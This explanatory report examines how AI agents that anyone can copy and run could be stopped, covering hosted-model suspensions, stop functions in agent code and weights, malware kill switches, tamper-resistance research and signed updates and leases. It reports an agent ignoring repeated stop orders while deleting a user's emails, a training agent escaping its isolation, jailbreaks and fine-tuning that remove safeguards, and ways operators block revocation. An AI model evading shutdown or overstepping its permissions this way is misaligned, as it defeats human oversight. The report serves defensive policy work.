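# Kill switches for AI agents that anyone can copy, modify and run

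## What running an open agent takes, and who can stop it

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, accounts or other software. An agent might answer a company's email, or find a bug in a program and publish the fix. A kill switch is any mechanism that lets someone halt a running system on demand. Industry has long relied on kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Georgetown research centre CSET, starts with the industrial version, a safety system that halts the process at a refinery or chemical plant when conditions turn dangerous.

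Most AI services have an obvious kill switch, because one company runs the model on its own computers and can turn it off. But some developers publish both the agent's code and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, alter and run both. Whoever runs a copy is its operator, and nobody keeps a list of operators. An operator who dislikes a safety feature can delete it and maintain the result as a fork, an independent version that the original developer does not control.

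US lawmakers have proposed bills that would require AI kill switches, but requiring one does not settle how anyone would stop copies of an agent scattered over thousands of machines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told the journalist Peter Hall that at a single site "you literally unplug a cable," but that a global shutdown would be "an almost impossible thing to do" (*What even is an AI kill switch?*, September 2026). The closest experience comes from malware, which defenders have tried for two decades to stop on machines they do not own.

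### Six parts, three setups

The model's weights produce the agent's decisions. The agent code is a program that sends the model a task, reads the reply, carries out whatever action the reply calls for, sends back the result and repeats. The two often run on different computers, because the code will run on almost anything while a large model needs expensive chips. Credentials (passwords, access keys, login tokens) let the agent into mailboxes, code repositories and, if another company hosts the model, the model itself. The agent needs a network connection to reach any of these. Somebody also has to pay, at least for electricity and often for rented computing or model access.

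Control over these parts depends on how the operator has put the agent together.

| Part | Hosted service | Open code calling a hosted model | Open code and open weights on the operator's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Provider | Model provider | Operator, who holds a full copy |
| Agent code | Provider | Operator | Operator |
| Computer | Provider or its cloud partner | Operator for the code, provider for the model | Operator, or a landlord if the machine is rented |
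| Credentials | Provider for the service; outside services for linked accounts | Model provider issues the key to the model; outside services issue the rest | Outside services only |
| Network access | Provider and its carriers | Operator, provider and their carriers | Operator and its carrier |
| Money | User pays the provider, which can close the account | Operator pays the provider, which can close the account | Operator pays for hardware and power, or pays a landlord |

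A provider that runs an agent's whole service can shut it down without anyone else's help. An operator who has the code, weights and hardware at home can keep the agent running without anyone's permission. Outsiders can still make it less useful by closing its accounts, and hosting and payment companies may be able to restrict it somewhat.

When open code calls a hosted model, the provider can refuse to answer, which leaves the program running with nothing to decide its next step. But the operator can usually switch the program to a different provider. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows how easy this is with a command-line tool that accepts a web address, a key and a model name, and works with any provider that follows OpenAI's interface. To try a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, he typed in Moonshot's address and key.

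Moonshot could withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro from every user until it published the weights on 4 November 2026. When Willison tried the model on 23 October, it existed only on Moonshot's service. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, states in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that nobody can recall a model after such a release and that users can strip out its safeguards. Moonshot's last chance to alter every future copy was before the release, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company then measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and deliberately reduced it.

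The strongest open-weight models are too large for most operators' own machines. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Maier reports. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Few people own a machine like that, so most operators would have to rent one, and its owner could switch it off. Smaller models can run on personal computers. In November 2026, Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop; at the same compression, its weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models of a year or less before. An agent running on its operator's own machine, which no rental company can switch off, is therefore likely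 to be weaker, by up to a year of progress if that finding still holds.

### A hosted model goes dark: June 2026

The clearest recent case of a large-scale stop involved two models that Anthropic hosts, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

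Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive ordered the company to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer worldwide the same day. Its other models stayed available.

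The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller explanation. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic thought this a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so its view of how serious the jailbreak was deserves some caution, though the dates and mechanics of the shutdown are less open to argument.

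On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users globally on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Changing the product in this way is another power a host has, less drastic than switching it off. Anthropic made the change for everybody at once, and no customer could keep the June version.

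Willison (2026), an outside user, timed the shutdown and reported it in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's notice. He could still use the model at 9:01 pm, and then ran a script that sent it the word "hi" about once a minute. The 36th attempt got a reply. The 37th got an error at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the directive had arrived. He tested only one account through one route into the service, so other customers may have lost access earlier or later.

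The directive made Fable 5 unavailable worldwide for 19 days, but it did not remove the agents that people had built on it. Willison's own program was unharmed. The error message reported that Fable 5 was unavailable and recommended another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. An agent whose code switched models automatically after such an error could have resumed work within seconds, while other agents would have waited until their operators changed a setting.

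Hosts can act much faster than this on their own systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and its companion page, *Control Room*, describe a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

### Ability, authority and verification

The term "kill switch" combines three things: the technical ability to halt a system, the authority to order the halt, and the ability to check that it worked. These tend to be close together when the system runs in one company's data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control the "intervention owner" and point out that this party need not be the developer or owner of the technology.

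In June 2026, Anthropic had the ability to shut down access to Mythos, and the US government had the authority to order it to do so. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anyone with an account and a few lines of code could check whether access had been shut off. The order named foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to cut off only them, so US citizens lost access as well. This mismatch between what the government ordered and what the company could do caused much of the collateral damage.

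Agents that run inside a managed system can be stopped more selectively. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that customers can use it to halt a single request, a session, one agent or a whole company account, and that the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. This works only if the agent has to use credentials that the system can block. An agent working on local files with local weights may need none.

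The ability to stop an agent is also of little use until someone decides to stop it. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report that summarizes the company's account. A 35-second switch shortens only the last step of that sequence. Vermeer told Hall that companies have an incentive not to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown loses the company money and weakens its competitive position.

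When an agent with open weights runs on a private machine, its operator can stop it, but possibly nobody else can. A court or government may have every right to order a halt, but it has to direct that order to an operator who may be anonymous or abroad. It is also harder to confirm that the agent has stopped. If it no longer answers messages, outsiders can't tell whether the operator shut it down, disconnected it for an hour, or moved it to a new address under a new name.

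Feldgoise and colleagues list what an official would need to know before ordering a stop: where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to contact them, and how to confirm the result. Anthropic's customers and the Commerce Department could have found most of this in public information. For an unknown copy of an open agent, the official may not even be able to find out where the incident comes from.

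### How capable are the models that nobody can suspend?

Open-weight models are months behind closed ones. If they were years behind, most of this would matter little. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

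These figures rise between releases. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, using a different index, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026.

Hacking ability is closer to what worried the US government in June, and open models have taken longer to catch up in that area. Alexander Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model on such tasks at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet out. When AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new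 cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Neither model completed the hardest range.

The government ordered Claude Fable 5 offline for foreign nationals in June. Less than six months later, an American company had published the weights of Ergo, which equals Fable 5 on Raschka's index, and a Chinese company had published the weights of Kimi, which rivals the less restricted Mythos 5 on those three ranges. The government can still order Anthropic to suspend a model, but such an order would not switch off downloaded copies of Ergo or Kimi. On present evidence, open models catch up roughly three to seven months after a closed model's release, so suspending a hosted model delays access to similar capabilities only until then.

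### Counting the copies that keep running

For a hosted model a stop is close to all or nothing. For scattered copies it will nearly always be partial, and a simple measure helps in comparing one method with another. Let N be the number of copies running. A stop signal of some kind reaches a share r of them. Of the copies it reaches, a share c comply. Of those that comply, a share k stay stopped, meaning that nobody restarts them. The number still running is then

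N(1 − rck).

Suppose there are 10,000 copies running. The shutdown signal reaches 80% of them (r = 0.8), 70% of those shut down (c = 0.7), and 90% of those stay down (k = 0.9). The signal then reaches 8,000 copies, 5,600 shut down, and 5,040 stay down. That leaves 4,960 running, nearly half, even though each of the three shares is fairly high. Of those, 2,000 never received the signal, 2,400 received it but kept running, and 560 shut down but came back.

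Each group in this breakdown calls for a different remedy. A better broadcast channel, for example, would not stop the 2,400 copies whose operators have removed the code that obeys it. Because the shares multiply, a given increase stops the most copies when it is made to the lowest share. In this example, raising c from 0.7 to 0.8 would stop another 720 copies, while raising k from 0.9 to 1 would stop another 560. Stopping all but 100 of the 10,000 copies would require the three shares to average about 99.7%.

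For Fable 5 itself, all three were presumably close to 1, since it ran only on computers where Anthropic could cut off access. For agents built on Fable 5, k was lower to the extent that operators switched to another model, and nobody has published how many did.

The formula counts every copy equally, though one copy on a rented cluster may matter more than a thousand on laptops. An operator who intends harm is also more likely than most to hide from the signal, remove the code that responds to it and restart afterwards, so a method could stop 95% of all copies and hardly any of the dangerous ones. N also changes over time. If the 4,960 surviving copies in the example doubled, through new downloads or because the agents copied themselves, 9,920 would be running, almost as many as before the signal went out.

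## Stop functions built into the code or the weights

The simplest way to get a stop function into thousands of copies of an agent is to build it into the original before anyone downloads it. How useful the function remains depends on where in the agent it sits and what operators do to their copies.

### An inbox in February 2026

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, lost control of her agent in February 2026. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people run on their own computers and instruct by chat message. Hers ran on a Mac mini and had access to her email. She had told it to look through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she approved. According to her account, reposted on Willison's blog (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program replaces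 the older part of a long conversation with a summary so that the rest fits into what the model can read at once. Her instruction to wait was lost during compaction.

The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows it running one command after another, including one with the comment "Nuclear option" that was meant to trash everything older than 15 February except a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked from her phone what it was doing, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, puts the loss at hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

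The method most people would try first had no effect, even though these were close to the best conditions for stopping an agent. The operator wanted it to stop, noticed the problem at once and was close enough to run to the computer.

### Where a stop function can sit

A chat message is a weak way to stop an agent because the model receives it as more text. It works only if the program passes it on, the model treats it as more important than the task in hand, and the model then stops issuing commands. Compaction explains why Yue's agent lost its original instruction, but not why it carried on after three fresh orders to stop. The screenshot does not show which step failed.

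A stop function is more reliable in the agent program, because all messages and actions pass through it. The developer can have the program compare each incoming message with a fixed stop word before the model receives it, and check before each action whether someone has sent that word. If so, the program ends the agent's loop, whatever the model's last output was. This takes a few lines of ordinary code and gives the same result every time. The developer must also account for commands that are already running. One command in Yue's screenshot included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a loop like that can go on deleting after the program that launched it has quit.

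The operating system can end the agent's process and its loops without the agent program's cooperation. If that fails, the owner can unplug the machine. This is the strongest stop available against a malfunction, but only someone who controls the machine can use it.

A developer could build a stop function into the model's weights by training the model to halt whenever a particular signal appeared in its input. This function would survive more modifications than one in the agent's code, because it would remain even if an operator replaced that code with a new program around the same model. But trained behavior is less dependable than a line of code, and the program still has to act on the model's reply. If the model answers that it has stopped, the program can ask again or send the task to a different model.

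Operators are free to alter both the code and the weights. Malware offers some evidence of how people use that freedom, since criminals have copied malware that contained a way to stop it or undo its damage.

### Hidden Tear and EDA2

In August 2015 Utku Sen, a security researcher based in Turkey, published Hidden Tear on the code-sharing site GitHub. The program was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. WatchGuard's *Hidden Tear* describes it as the first well-known open-source ransomware. Sen presented it as educational, but according to Business Insider's *A security researcher created a dangerous virus for fun*, he also hoped that amateur criminals would choose his code over the alternatives, so that he could decrypt their victims' files through a weakness he had left in it. He later published another program, EDA2, with the same aim.

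Softpedia's *Security researcher claims political harassment* explains that Sen put the weaknesses in different places. Hidden Tear's was in the encryption, so Sen could recover any file locked by an unmodified copy without needing anything from the criminals. EDA2's encryption had no such flaw, but Sen hid an account of his own in the control panel that came with the code. A gang using EDA2 would run the panel on its own server, which stored the decryption keys, and Sen could log in and fetch them. The weaknesses let Sen reverse the damage afterwards but didn't stop the ransomware from running.

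The plan worked for Hidden Tear at first. Criminals used the code to build a ransomware family, Cryptear.B. Security Affairs reports that Sen's flaw made it possible to recover files encrypted by Cryptear.B and another family, Linux.Encoder.

In January 2016 a gang used EDA2 to make ransomware that added ".magic" to the names of the files it locked. The gang ran its control server on a free hosting service. Tripwire reports that the host took the server down after a complaint, and the database of keys was lost with it. Sen's secret account was still in the code, but the server he needed to log in to was gone. The gang did not need to find or remove the safeguard for it to fail. Reporting a criminal server usually helps, but in this case it removed the victims' best chance of getting their files back.

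The gang then tried to extort Sen, offering to decrypt victims' files for free if he took his projects off GitHub and paid three bitcoins. He refused, according to Security Affairs. SecurityWeek's *Malware Developers Blackmail Creator of Open-Source Ransomware* reports that he had already deleted EDA2 after discovering his mistake, and he eventually withdrew Hidden Tear as well. But other people had cloned the code by then. WatchGuard reports that criminals edited out the backdoor and still attack victims with variants. Trend Micro's *Ransomware Recap* describes one variant, called May, which builds on Hidden Tear's code and uses the strong encryption standards AES-256 and RSA-4096.

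Sen had an advantage that the developer of an open agent would lack, because the criminals who first copied his code did not know about the weakness. When a developer announces a stop function in the documentation, anyone who copies the code can know about it from the start. EDA2's safeguard also failed for a reason unrelated to secrecy. It relied on a server that Sen did not control, and the server disappeared before he could use it.

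### WannaCry's domain check

The WannaCry ransomware had a stop function that worked across the world within hours, possibly by accident. WannaCry began spreading at about 8 am UTC on 12 May 2017, moving by itself between computers through a flaw in Windows. DW's *Spread of global cyberattack curbed* (2017) reports that the attack hit computers in nearly 100 countries.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, obtained a sample that afternoon. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes what followed. He ran the sample on a test machine and saw it try to contact an unregistered web domain, so he registered it. This was routine for him, as he had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive traffic meant for a malware's controllers. A sinkhole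 shows which machines are infected and sometimes lets defenders interfere with the malware.

WannaCry tried to connect to the domain, quit if it got through, and went ahead with the attack if it did not. For several hours Hutchins did not know that registering the domain had stopped it. An employee who read the code told him that the registration had set off the encryption, while a researcher at the security company Proofpoint had tweeted the opposite. To find out, Hutchins ran the sample again, and nothing happened. He then changed a setting on the test machine so that it could not reach the domain, and WannaCry encrypted the machine.

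Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry can be sure why the check was there. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions a theory that the attackers wanted a brake in case the malware spread out of control. Hutchins thinks they were trying to avoid analysis. Some test environments answer every domain lookup, even for nonexistent domains, so malware can treat such an answer as a sign that it is being analysed. The Necurs malware queries five random domains for this purpose and quits if all five return the same address. WannaCry used one fixed domain, so once Hutchins owned it, every copy that could reach it got an answer and quit.

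Hutchins's registration of the domain prevented new encryptions and further spread, but it didn't help people whose files WannaCry had already locked, as DW noted the next day. The stop worked only on copies that could reach the domain, so a company that blocked the address as suspicious would have reactivated the malware inside its own network. Hutchins credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with helping to keep people from mistaking his sinkholes for the criminals' servers. Somebody also has to keep the domain running for as long as infected machines remain.

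Hutchins warned that he had stopped only this sample, and that the attackers could remove the check and try again. On 15 May, three days after the outbreak began, the security company Check Point found a new sample that used a different domain. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that its researchers registered that domain too and saw about one connection per second. The check worked as before, and the rest of the code was similar. Registering the domain worked only because whoever released this version had left the check in.

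### Mirai after its author published the code

Mirai is malware that breaks into home routers, cameras and video recorders by trying common factory-set passwords. It joins them into a botnet, a group of infected machines that someone controls through command-and-control servers. Its operators used the botnet to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. Mirai had no known equivalent of WannaCry's domain check. Its history shows how quickly control can split among different operators once the source code is public.

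*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked Mirai infections for seven months by watching 4.7 million internet addresses for the botnet's distinctive scanning traffic. The botnet emerged on 1 August 2016 and had 64,500 devices within 20 hours. It held between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November and had shrunk to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

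On 30 September 2016, during this growth, a user named Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on Hackforums. *Mirai DDoS Trojan behind KrebsOnSecurity attack; code made public by author* (Pascu, 2016) quotes the user's explanation: "I made my money, there's lots of eyes looking at IOT now". IoT, the internet of things, means connected household and office devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2016), a security news site that Mirai had attacked nine days earlier, predicted a flood of new botnets.

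Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 clusters of Mirai command-and-control servers that shared no infrastructure. They could not prove that each cluster had a different operator, but there was clearly more than one operator, because Mirai botnets attacked each other's servers. Three weeks after the release of Mirai's source code, a newer cluster attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter. A defender who had switched off the original botnet in September would have had to deal with dozens of others by February.

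Mirai's published code contained a list of addresses that the malware should not scan, including those of the US Department of Defense. The operator of one of the largest clusters took the department off the list. The exclusion was not a stop function, but it was a limit that Mirai's creators had chosen. However, the cluster that attacked Dyn, the largest by the researchers' measure, showed no sign of changes to its programs over time. Some successful copiers evidently leave working code alone, so a hidden stop function in the published source might have survived in a few large botnets, at least until the first time anyone used it.

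In December 2017 the US Justice Department announced that Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman had pleaded guilty to operating the original Mirai. Their involvement had ended more than a year earlier, when Jha posted the code, and other criminals had carried on with variants. The three agreed to help the FBI and researchers in return for lighter sentences, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs* by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices. But they could not recall the copies. As far as Antonakakis and colleagues could tell, the botnets shrank because of work on the infected devices' own networks. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers, and infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5%, which suggests that the company had acted too.

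Ten years on, botnets built from Mirai's code are bigger than the original ever was. ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026), using data from the security organisations Pulsedive and Spamhaus, counts more than 116 variants and 21,000 malware samples. Aisuru, a variant first identified in 2024, infects routers and video recorders. Its offshoot Kimwolf, first active in October 2025, infects Android devices such as smart TVs. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* attributes to the pair an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on KrebsOnSecurity. By March 2026, Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets had together taken over more than three million devices, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Police seized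 control servers that month, but Censys still found Aisuru infrastructure growing in the summer.

New botnets based on Mirai also keep appearing. Evooo1Bot has been attacking devices since July 2026. It reuses the attack engine from Mirai's published source and adds features such as encrypted communication with its controllers, according to *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (ASCII.jp, 2026), a Japanese edition of a report by the security company Fortinet. Poireault (2026), in *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies*, reports that it turns victims' devices into lasting proxies, machines that relay other people's traffic. If Jha had built a stop function into Mirai in 2016, he could not have expected it to remain in Evooo1Bot.

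### Putting the stop in the weights

Malware authors could delete Sen's backdoor because they could read the code and find it. A stop function might seem safer in a model's weights, because they are billions of numbers and a trained behavior has no single line to delete.

Training a model to halt on a signal should not be especially hard. Researchers already know how to create backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, and a developer could use the same technique to make a model halt. An expiry date is harder because weights contain no clock. The model gets the date from text supplied by the operator's program, so an operator could keep using an expired model by giving it a false date.

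The larger difficulty with training a model to obey stop signals is that further training can generally remove the behaviour. The best recent evidence on how easily this happens concerns refusals of harmful requests, so it applies to stop signals only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, because in both cases a developer trains a model not to proceed and an operator may want it to.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, each with up to 8 billion parameters, against nine kinds of tampering. For each combination, it ran 40 trials to find the most damaging settings. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker. An automated grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to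 1, where 1 means a compliant, specific and convincing answer.

Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind of tampering, with a worst-case score above 0.74. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A few preliminary tests on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

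They then applied seven published defences, each of which changes how the developer trains the model before release. Four made almost no difference. On two of the three models tested, the average score after malicious tampering stayed within 0.04 of the undefended version's. Two others badly damaged the Llama models, cutting the general test score from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the harmfulness mostly remained. The last, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

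Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, a short run of further training on mostly harmless data. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Against the full-strength attack, the tuned defences still left scores of 0.82 or more. A safeguard in the weights may therefore survive a little training on unsuitable data but still fail against someone trying to remove it.

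Developers' own figures for tamper resistance should be read with some caution. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a review by Stephen Casper and co-authors, reports that inventors of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the review. Most developers of leading open-weight models publish no tampering tests. The only exception the reviewers knew of was OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which the company reported the results of hostile training before release.

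The most durable safeguard so far is to filter dangerous material from the data before the model learns from it, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes. The resulting models appeared to resist more hostile training than any earlier study had tried. An attacker has to teach them the missing knowledge from the beginning instead of unlocking knowledge they already have. The method does not carry over to kill switches, because a developer adds a stop function to a model that can otherwise do the work, and no missing knowledge protects that function. Filtering could make a model worse at dangerous tasks, but it would not give anyone a way to halt it.

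A developer could instead keep the stop signal secret, so that operators would not know what to train away. This is Sen's approach again, and it would probably stop working just as quickly. Operators would learn that the signal existed the first time their agents stopped, and could then restore a saved copy of the weights and look for a fix. Anyone who discovered the signal could also halt other people's agents by putting it in a web page or email that the agents were likely to read.

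### Operators who leave the stop in

A built-in stop works on a copy if the operator has left it in place and whatever it depends on is still there. That makes it far better suited to accidents than to misuse. Yue had no reason to remove a stop function from OpenClaw. She wanted one that worked, and a simple check in the agent program could have saved her from having to run to her computer. The criminals who cloned Hidden Tear did have a reason to remove its backdoor, because they wanted victims to pay and it interfered with that.

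Inertia helps with the first group. Most people run software largely as it arrives and keep running it that way for a long time. In July 2026, Censys found more than 500,000 machines still running Boa, a web server that its developers discontinued in 2005. If popular agent programs came with a reliable stop command switched on, a large share of operators would probably leave it on. In the formula N(1 − rck), the share of copies that comply, c, could then be high among people who mean no harm, with almost no effort. But inertia also means that copies people downloaded before the developer added the stop may run without it for years.

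Built-in stops can also work against careless offenders. Sen rescued some victims of the first people to copy Hidden Tear, and Check Point could stop the second WannaCry sample because somebody had left the domain check in. It would be unwise to count on this with agents. Sen's plan depended on amateurs who could not find or repair the flaw themselves. An amateur today can ask a coding model to find and delete a stop function, and an open agent that writes software may be able to delete one from its own code.

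Even some well-meaning operators will lose the stop function without noticing. Hossain and colleagues found that further training weakened models' refusals even when the data was harmless, so a company that adapts an open model to its customer service could accidentally weaken the model's trained response to a stop signal. This is a good reason to put the main stop in the agent program, where ordinary retraining cannot affect it. Other operators will remove the function on purpose because they do not trust it. Anybody who bought the right domain could have stopped WannaCry, but a hospital would not want to let a stranger stop its scheduling agent so easily. The hospital would have more reason to keep the function if the program accepted stop messages only if they carried a valid digital signature from someone the hospital had chosen to trust.

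## Signed updates and revocation messages

A digital signature lets a program check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it since. Only the holder of a secret signing key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the hospital built a trusted authority's public key into its scheduling agent, the agent could ignore stop messages from anyone else.

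Developers could build on the way software publishers already protect updates. Many programs update themselves over the internet, and a forged update would give an attacker control of every machine that installed it, so many publishers sign their releases.

### From release to installation

The publisher runs the new release through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint. The publisher then writes the fingerprint into a description file, adds a version number and an expiry date, signs the description with the secret key and uploads everything.

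The client is the part of the installed program that looks for updates. It downloads the description and checks the signature against a public key that came with the original installation. It also checks that the expiry date has not passed and that the version is no older than the last one it received, so that nobody can pass off an old release with known flaws as a new one. Then it downloads the release and checks that its fingerprint matches the one in the description. The client installs the release only if every check passes. Otherwise, the old version normally keeps running.

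A developer could stop an agent by publishing a signed update that does nothing except quit. Alternatively, the developer could write the agent program to halt when it receives a signed revocation message, a notice that clients should no longer accept a particular version or key.

The signature on an update or revocation message only proves who sent it. It has no effect on a client if the operator has deleted the code that responds to such messages. The operator can also keep that code and replace the developer's public key with a new one, however strong the cryptography is. The resulting fork accepts orders from its new maintainer and rejects the original developer's orders as forgeries.

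### The Update Framework

Relying on a single signing key is risky. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examined the update systems of the time and found that those with signed files accepted the signature of one key. It describes two break-ins from around August 2008. At Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system, an intruder got the signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat believed that special hardware had kept the key itself safe, but it had no secure way to make customers' machines reject the files. At Fedora, a related project, an intruder reached the server that held the signing key. Fedora then sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had.

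They proposed The Update Framework (TUF), which divides the publisher's authority among four roles with separate keys. The role names below are current; the 2010 paper calls the snapshot role "release".

| Role | What it signs | How the publisher keeps the keys | What a thief could do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, several keyholders, rarely used | Everything, including malicious updates |
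| Targets | The list of available files and their fingerprints | Several keyholders | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version of each list | Often a single key | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is newest | Online, a single automated key | Hide new updates for a limited time |

A thief without the root keys would need to control the targets, snapshot and timestamp roles together to install malicious software. The root and targets roles should also have a threshold, so that clients accept a file only if at least m of n keyholders have signed it. If the threshold is three out of five, two stolen keys are not enough to get a file accepted. The publisher can then replace the stolen keys by having the root keyholders sign a new list of trusted keys.

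TUF also deals with attackers who have no keys. Somebody who controls the client's network connection can replay an old, validly signed file so that the client finds nothing new. Samuel and colleagues call this a freeze attack, and it would be an obvious way to hide a revocation message from an agent. TUF defends against it with a timestamp file that expires quickly, whereas a root file can last for years. The client downloads the timestamp first, and if the newest one it can get has expired, it can detect that something is wrong. If mirror servers copy the publisher's files once a day, the timestamp's expiry time cannot be much shorter than one or two days.

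The Update Framework's specification accepts that an attacker in the middle of a connection can always block updates. It requires only that the framework detect the problem, and it leaves the response to the application. An agent could halt when its timestamp expires, or it could log a warning and keep running for months.

Technology companies and open-source organisations use TUF in production, and carmakers use a variant called Uptane for wireless vehicle updates, according to TUF's page on the Python Package Index. A similar arrangement protects Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software. Five keyholders signed its root of trust in 2021, according to *signing is for the bad days* (2026). Adoption has been slower at the Python Package Index itself, from which Python programmers download shared code. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for it in 2010. The Python community accepted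 a formal plan in February 2020 and held a key-signing ceremony that October, according to the project's news page, but the plan had still not reached production in July 2024, according to EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024).

### Revocation messages and leases

An agent that never receives a revocation message keeps running, whether the connection failed or the operator blocked the sender. A lease is a signed permission to run until a stated time. The agent halts at that time unless it has received a new lease, so blocking the messages stops it.

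If an issuer of 24-hour leases stops granting them at noon on Monday, each unmodified copy halts 24 hours after its last renewal. If copies renew only when their leases run out, and the expiry times are spread evenly through the day, half the copies will have halted by midnight and the last will halt at noon on Tuesday. If they renew every hour, none will halt before 11 am on Tuesday, and all will have halted by noon.

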